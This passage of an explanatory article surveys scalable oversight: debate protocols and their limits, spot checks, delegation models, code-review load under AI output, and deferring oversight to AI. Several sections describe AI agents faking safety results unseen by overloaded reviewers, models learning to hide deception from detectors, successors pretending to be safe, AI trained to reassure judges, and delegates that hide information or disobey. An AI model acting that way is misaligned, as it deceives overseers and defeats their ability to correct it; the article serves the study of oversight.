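| 50 | Majority | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 99 | All must support | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

If every part is necessary, as in the last row, choosing branches this way saves nothing.

The guarantee is stronger than in prover-estimator debate. It applies to each question separately, not only on average, and following the protocol honestly is the best strategy for both debaters, whatever the other does. This should make training easier. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy can depend on Alice's, so the researchers recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

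### Why fewer checks are not enough

A cleverer choice of branches can't do much better. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that if ρ is at least a given value at every node, any method that gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε needs at least

(1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

human judgements. For ρ = 4, three levels and a 5% error rate, the minimum is 58. The protocol itself needs about 190 judgements to catch 95% of false answers, so it isn't far from the limit.

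This is because a liar can hide errors wherever the checker is least likely to look. Suppose the checker examines one of the 66 supporting papers. However the checker chooses, some group of 17 papers has at most a 17/66 chance of including the one examined, and Alice can put her lies in that group. In the proof, the checker has help from an honest Bob and can see the whole tree, but neither lowers the minimum.

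The proof assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different and that human judgement is a black box, meaning the checker can see a person's answers but learns nothing about how the person reached them. A method that used knowledge of how people judge to predict where they would be consistent might need fewer checks. The paper describes it as doubtful that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, but leaves open whether a weaker assumption would help.

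### What the theorems assume

In the 99-paper protocol, a person's answer to a bottom-level question is correct by definition. The person always gives the same answer, and Alice and Bob can't influence it. If the judge is wrong about what counts as sound evidence, the protocol enforces that mistake throughout the tree.

Even a judge who reaches the right verdict may form a wrong impression. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can choose which true evidence to present and how to frame it. For example, a debate might establish that a neighbourhood has had only two burglaries but still leave a home buyer with a wrong idea of how safe it is.

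The theorems also require a correct aggregation rule that everyone accepts before the debate starts. If the debaters in the earlier network example agree that the network is safe whenever the server and the router are each safe alone, Alice can answer every sub-question truthfully and win even if the network is unsafe, because Bob has no lie to expose. The protocol checks only the answers in the tree, so the person still has to make sure that the tree contains the right questions.

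An honest Alice also has to be able to answer every sub-question she raises. This is hard if she is like the translator in Wei Dai's example and relies on experience she can't put into steps.

### True answers that lose

Some correct answers have no stable decomposition that Alice can find. If 50 of 99 papers support a claim and no other evidence is available, she can't defend it under a limit of 4. A long mathematical proof usually lacks one too, because a single wrong step invalidates it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling such claims separately, with proofs that a computer can check.

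The home buyer had five conditions for a neighbourhood, one of which was quiet. If Alice says that a neighbourhood meets all five, a lie about any one of them could make her conclusion wrong, so ρ is 5 and a limit of 4 rules out her argument. If she says that the neighbourhood is unsuitable because it is too noisy, Bob only has to check the noise, and ρ is 1. The protocol therefore makes it much easier to defend a correct rejection than a correct recommendation. This is safer for the buyer, but may leave them without any recommendation.

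Alice needs only one stable decomposition, so if her case for a true claim is unstable, she can sometimes fix it by finding more evidence. In the programming example, she could supply enough overlapping tests that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them. But if a recommendation depends on five separate facts, more evidence for each fact doesn't remove the need to check all five. The only options then are to allow a higher ρ and do more checks, or to ask a question with a more robust answer.

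### Spot checks without an opponent

Debate needs two models of roughly equal ability, and at least one has to be honest. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a person can sometimes manage with one untrusted model. This works when the final result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the human judgements behind it change. The person can then check a random sample, and the number of judgements needed is roughly proportional to 1/ε.

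In the 99-paper example, changing any 16 answers leaves the majority as it was, so ε is about 16%. If Alice's lies do change the majority, checking one paper chosen at random from all 99 would find a lie at least 17% of the time, compared with 26% if Bob chooses only from the papers that Alice says are supportive. Choosing from all 99 therefore takes somewhat more checks, but the person doesn't need an opponent.

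Spot checks are harder when later questions depend on earlier answers, because the model could change those earlier answers between checks. In one version of the method, the model must first send a checksum, a short summary computed from its full record of questions and answers, which limits how much of the record it can change afterwards. The method also needs a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas Alice can invent her decomposition during the debate.

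Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could be made robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes, but it doesn't make every conclusion robust. If a conclusion depends on 100 necessary facts and three people judge each one, changing two of the 300 answers can still overturn it. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-model method of this kind can work for every computation, since some results depend on every answer being right.

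### Experiments with models

The papers that introduced prover-estimator debate and the 99-paper protocol contain theorems but no experiments with language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest some experiments, such as giving the two debaters different jobs and asking for explicit probabilities. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, large-scale training in 2025 already used a similar method in mathematics, with one model criticising a proof and another criticising the criticism.

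Most experiments have tested ordinary debates, in which a judge reads two sides' written arguments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises studies from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after consulting a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The human advisers often caused errors by obscuring relevant evidence, which an opponent could have pointed out.

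More recent results depend on who is judging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total, on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A smaller rise on related topics, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Weaker AI judges did not improve in the same way, which matters for recursive oversight because models would have to do most of the judging in a large tree.

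Debate also depends on honest debaters having an advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measured what models believed before debating and found that the models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. This is encouraging, but the questions were subjective, so the experiment couldn't show whether true answers win, and a model that believes something false may have the same advantage.

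The gap in ability between judge and debater matters too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four kinds of oversight game, in which weaker overseers had to control stronger systems. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but every method did worse as the stronger system improved. None of these experiments measured ρ for the arguments that models make, so it's still hard to say how often a person could trust a large tree after opening only a few dozen of its branches.

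## What the person at the top must still do

Under the debate protocols, the person at the top still has to state the goal, accept a first way of splitting it, decide how much checking is enough, and answer for the outcome. Assistants can help with the first three, but the person must still do some of each.

An assistant can remind a home buyer of things that other buyers forgot, such as noise, but only the buyer can say how much quiet is worth to them. In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo want an AI delegate to try to do only what a person intends, within the tasks the person has handed over. They are wary of an AI that pursues what the person would want if better informed, because it might decide that it understands the person better than the person does, then hide information or disobey. The drawback is that their delegate won't stop a buyer from making a series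 of bad choices, so whoever sets the goal must still answer for mistakes in it.

Assistants can propose several first decompositions and criticise each other's, so the buyer doesn't have to invent one. But the buyer must still judge the one they accept, because correct answers to the sub-questions don't reveal that a sub-question is missing, as in the network example.

Assistants can also estimate how much each extra check would reduce the risk of a wrong answer. The acceptable risk depends on what the buyer could lose. A 5% chance of choosing badly may be fine for a month's rental but far too high for a purchase.

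### Doing, checking and answering for the work

When an accountant prepares a tax return, a second accountant could check it, and the taxpayer may have to pay the penalty if it is wrong. So one person can do the work, another can be able to check it, and a third can be *accountable* for it, which means having to explain the result to others and bear the consequences. Every node is responsible for getting its own part right, but it can't be accountable in this sense because it can't bear consequences such as a fine.

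A person can approve work without being able to check it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that approving AI-written output without understanding it is meaningless. They note that Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. On Anthropic's scale, this means the AI completes most of a task from a general request while a human supervises, corrects and approves, none of which requires the human to understand the work.

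Handing over the work can also make people worse at checking it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers learned a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code. Someone who delegates everything may therefore gradually lose the ability to check the work.

### A limited budget for each action

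In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on iterated amplification, argues that discussions of oversight often neglect the most important case. In that case, an AI takes too many actions for people to investigate them all, though a human could understand any one of them after enough investigation. People tend to imagine instead an AI whose actions have subtle properties that no human could understand.

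The limit is then the *per-action oversight budget*, the amount of human work available to judge each action. Suppose a team has 400 hours a week to review 800 code changes, which is half an hour for each. If finding a hidden security flaw takes three hours, the team will probably miss it, even though any member could find it with enough time. With 8,000 changes, the team has three minutes for each. A debate that directs a reviewer to the suspicious function could make the same check take much less time. Shlegeris thinks oversight methods are mainly for reducing the work each check takes.

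He accepts that some actions could be so subtle that judging one would take more resources than the entire project. Those actions might as well be impossible to check. But he expects much of the danger to come from early systems that aren't much smarter than humans, and he finds it implausible that their dangerous actions would go undetected in an investigation that used all of the project's resources.

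If large models learn from fewer examples, developers training such systems may do best to collect far fewer human judgements and spend much more on each. Shlegeris also separates *throughput*, the number of judgements a team can make, from *latency*, the time each takes to arrive. A team with plenty of reviewers may still leave its agents waiting for permission to act.

A commenter asked what it would mean to understand one action, such as a left turn in a maze, without understanding the whole route. One reply was that the reviewer only has to know how good the chosen action was, not what the best one would have been. To judge a code change, the reviewer still has to understand its purpose, its tests and some of the surrounding program. If an action makes sense only as part of a long plan, the review budget has to cover enough of the plan to judge the action.

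### Which decisions are worth delegating

A person with a limited budget must choose which decisions to hand over. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for someone who is unsure about an agent's beliefs, values and *reach*, meaning the options open to it.

They start with a person who would let the agent make any decision at all. Suppose the two have the same values. Let X be any uncertain payoff, A(X) the agent's estimate of it, and E the person's own expectation. The person *totally trusts* the agent if, for every X and every number t,

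E[X | A(X) ≥ t] ≥ t.

The condition is that if the person learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least t, the person also expects it to be at least t. An earlier theorem shows that delegating is at least as good as deciding alone in every possible decision exactly when this condition holds. A buyer who thinks an agent is too optimistic about old houses doesn't meet it, so there will be some decision about an old house that the buyer would rather make alone.

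The condition is even stricter if the person and the agent may have different values. For any two options, if the person learns exactly what the agent believes and wants and still prefers one, the agent must prefer it too. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment.

Delegating particular kinds of decision can make sense with much less. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. On her own, she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob learns one value that is not in the box before he decides. If he shared her values, he would leave the box shut after ruling out 8, and she would get 2.33 on average. But when he opens it, his payoff is equally likely to be 4 more or 3 less than hers, so he sometimes opens a bad box or refuses a good one. This misalignment lowers Alice's average by 0.42, more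 than the 0.33 that Bob's information adds. She would get 1.92 on average by delegating, so she should decide for herself.

Delegating can be worthwhile when the other person has access to more options. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values. Alice has access to three boxes, with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67, and would leave the last one shut. Bob has access to those three and two others, worth 2.5 and 5 on average. If every available box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages 0.67 and Bob 1.9, so she would gain by delegating even if he kept 1 for himself. Wider access can also do harm, since Bob's extra boxes might be much worse.

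The model assumes that both sides hold consistent probabilities and maximise expected value. Herrmann and colleagues say this is rarely true in practice, particularly for AI systems based on neural networks. The person also needs reasonable probabilities for what the agent wants, which may be the hardest thing to find out. Still, the buyer in the house tree has good reason to let assistants look up crime figures but not sign the contract.

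### Why a rational worker may check too little

Alice receives whatever is in the box, but an employee who delegates badly may lose much less than the employer does. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study a worker who chooses the probability d of giving a task to an AI, and the effort s to spend checking the result. The worker alone succeeds with probability p_w and the AI with probability p_a. If φ(s) is the chance of noticing an error by the AI, the overall chance of success is

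(1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w.

The last term covers cases where the AI fails and the worker notices, then does the task correctly. More checking finds more errors, but with diminishing returns. The worker weighs success against effort, while the employer has different stakes in success and may count only part of the worker's effort.

For any fixed level of checking, the worker's benefit rises or falls in a straight line as d increases. The worker therefore does best by delegating either everything or nothing, except when the two are equally good, and two nearly identical workers can make opposite choices.

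In Huang and colleagues' illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. The employer gains 14 or loses 12, and its benefit falls by 30% of the worker's effort. A worker who can't detect the AI's errors will do the task by hand if it takes less than 1.4 units of effort, and hand it over unchecked if it takes more. At exactly 1.4 units, the two choices are equally good for the worker, but delegating reduces the employer's expected benefit from about 7.1 to 4.9.

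For a task that takes 3 units of effort by hand, the employer's benefit without AI is 6.6. With AI, the benefit rises to about 8.4 if the worker is good at checking (α = 1 on the paper's scale) but falls to 4.9 if the worker can't check at all. The main result is that AI can make good checkers more valuable to an employer and poor checkers less valuable, even when nobody is lazy or mistaken about what the AI can do.

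If the worker and employer had identical stakes and counted effort equally, the AI couldn't make the outcome worse in this model, because an extra option never leaves a rational person worse off. Huang and colleagues also find that better AI doesn't always help the employer, and neither do different incentives. Their main model covers one task at a time and assumes known success rates, but people who delegate in a tree face much the same choice at every level.

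### When everyone did only a little

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands* in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The house tree has the same problem. If the price node's warning about the two sales is dropped on the way up, and the buyer then can't afford a flat in the recommended area, everyone involved can blame somebody else.

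Thompson preferred to ask what each person had contributed and whether they acted knowingly and freely, rather than blame only the person at the top or blame everyone equally. Blaming only the person at the top excuses a node that dropped an important warning, and blaming everyone equally treats that node the same as one that looked up the crime figures correctly. A tree could help by keeping every question and answer, which few governments do. The records would show where the warning disappeared, though they wouldn't settle who should answer for the mistake. Tallinn and Ngo regard responsibility for an AI's behaviour as a question for politics and governance.

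Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that delegating a task involves transferring authority, responsibility and accountability as well as dividing the work, and that it requires clear limits on each participant's role. The right arrangement depends on the task. An automatic check may be enough for a mathematical proof, while open-ended research needs a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight. Sending an email needs tighter control than drafting one, because sending can't be undone. Monitoring can be continuous, periodic or triggered by events.

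They also borrow the idea of *span of control*, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. For AI agents, this is the number one person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. They don't give a single figure because critical tasks need closer attention than routine ones.

A slight misunderstanding can also pass all the way down a long chain of agents. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, each agent may see a permitted request and comply. Tomašev and colleagues call the range of instructions that someone carries out without questioning them the *zone of indifference*. They want agents to recognise requests that are permitted but ambiguous, and then challenge them or ask a human. This is difficult when each share of the work is very small because, as Wei Dai argued, nodes that see only fragments tend to miss ambiguity.

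Bodkin and colleagues say that whoever directed a piece of AI research and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, however much the AI did. They propose *comprehension audits* to test whether these people understand what they accepted. Independent auditors choose a piece of work and question the team behind it, like examiners at a thesis defence. The team can't use AI to generate its answers. At least one team member must be able to explain each important aspect, but no one person has to understand everything. Nobody has to explain a model's inner workings better than the field can.

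If a team fails an audit, releases that depend on its work stop until the team has fixed the problem. Auditors can't question everyone about everything, but if a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one piece in 20 would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues also hope the possibility of an audit will make people more careful. They cite experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

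### What happened to review when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged *pull requests* (proposed code changes) per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

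AI may not have caused all of this increase. He et al. compared developers with colleagues in the same month and estimate that adopting the tools and continuing to use them multiplied output by about 1.46. They can't determine the exact effect, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

Pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The table shows how review changed.

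| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Given the larger total, about nine times as many pull requests now had no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but silently approved twice as many. This is what we would expect from Shlegeris's argument when the number of actions grows faster than the time available to check them. Reviewers can read carefully and still approve without commenting, so the number of comments is only a rough measure of attention.

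Even so, the usual signs of trouble hardly appeared. The share of pull requests that developers merged slipped from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues consider essentially flat. But the merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because a more lenient review makes it easier to get a pull request merged.

Reverts, in which developers undo a merged change, are more informative. If weaker review had let through many more bad changes, reverts should have become more common, but their share of all pull requests fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature there. The researchers see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

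The revert rate isn't evidence that the code was as good as before, because the growing total dilutes the share of reverts. The number of reverts per developer still rose about 1.4-fold. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, and the data don't show whether they repaired old code or new. The revert rate also leaves out faults that nobody has found. The study covers one company with unusually favourable conditions for adopting AI.

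Automated reviewers may catch many faults, but people still have to decide how far to trust them. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention. 89% checked whether the AI's comments on pull requests were valid. This helps with false alarms, but when the AI overlooks a fault, there is no comment to check.

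### Handing over the oversight itself

People could go further and let AI systems take over the oversight. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes deferring on particular tasks from *full deference*. Under full deference, people trust AI with virtually all the work of developing its successors and managing the risks, and could not contain it if it were badly misaligned. Redwood Research would still leave humans the long-run decisions about values, such as how Earth should be governed. It considers rushing into full deference hugely risky, but thinks doing so may be the best option if there is no time for anything safer.

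The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer points out that people may hand over oversight without deciding to. In his example, AI agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day, and people still press a button to approve the results. Fifty reviewers working eight hours a day would have 2.4 minutes for each task and wouldn't know if the agents faked their safety results.

Clymer argues that handing over a task is safer than keeping human oversight if two conditions hold:

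- *Capability*: the agents are better than the people they replace at everything the task requires.
- *Trust*: the agents are about as safe as they appear to be, and will probably remain at least as safe as the people they replace until the task is finished.

Developers could test capability by working with the agents for months, or by removing a year of safety research from the agents' training data and seeing whether they rediscover it. Clymer expects trust to be harder to establish than capability. The agents don't have to be perfect, because they are being compared with real human overseers, who make mistakes and may leak secrets.

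One reason he gives for trusting agents is that if they behave well in tests, and aren't faking it, they should continue to behave well on similar tasks. No test can closely resemble a task that would take years, so the agents would have to keep testing one another as the work got harder. He also suggests arranging checks so that several agents would have to misbehave at about the same time to cause harm, and giving agents incentives to report each other. He grants that such checks would eventually fail as the agents became more capable.

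Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how people could train an AI to give them good arguments about AI safety if they can't tell good arguments from bad ones. He imagined a foundation that has a mistaken forecast about AI and holds essay contests to find its errors. Its judges always give the prize to someone who says the risk is even smaller than the foundation thinks, so an AI trained on their decisions would learn to reassure them.

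Clymer replied with a version of iterated amplification. An AI that imitates a researcher working for three months would build and check one that imitates six months of work, and so on up to decades. Each step would be small, so the main danger would be a successor that pretended to be safe. He thought people had to work out how to detect or prevent this in the first systems, and later systems could then watch their own successors.

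Another commenter asked what developers would do when they detected such a system, since training it not to show signs of deception might only teach it to hide them better. Others suggested using the detector only to reject models, then starting again with a different training method. This selects less strongly for models that evade the detector, but enough rejections could still favour such models.

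Someone else objected that several people with three months each can't generally replace one person with six, and that Ought had already tried roughly this without success. Clymer answered that he had chosen amplification because it was simple to discuss, but that he expected developers to train AI mostly on tasks with checkable answers and add some human oversight at the end.

His critics replied that this assumes good performance on checkable tasks will carry over to tasks nobody can check. Redwood Research faces the same difficulty. It hopes that sufficiently aligned and wise AI systems will make their successors more aligned and wise, and is fairly confident that something like this can happen. But it describes ensuring that further deference goes well as an open-ended task on which people can't effectively check the AI's work.
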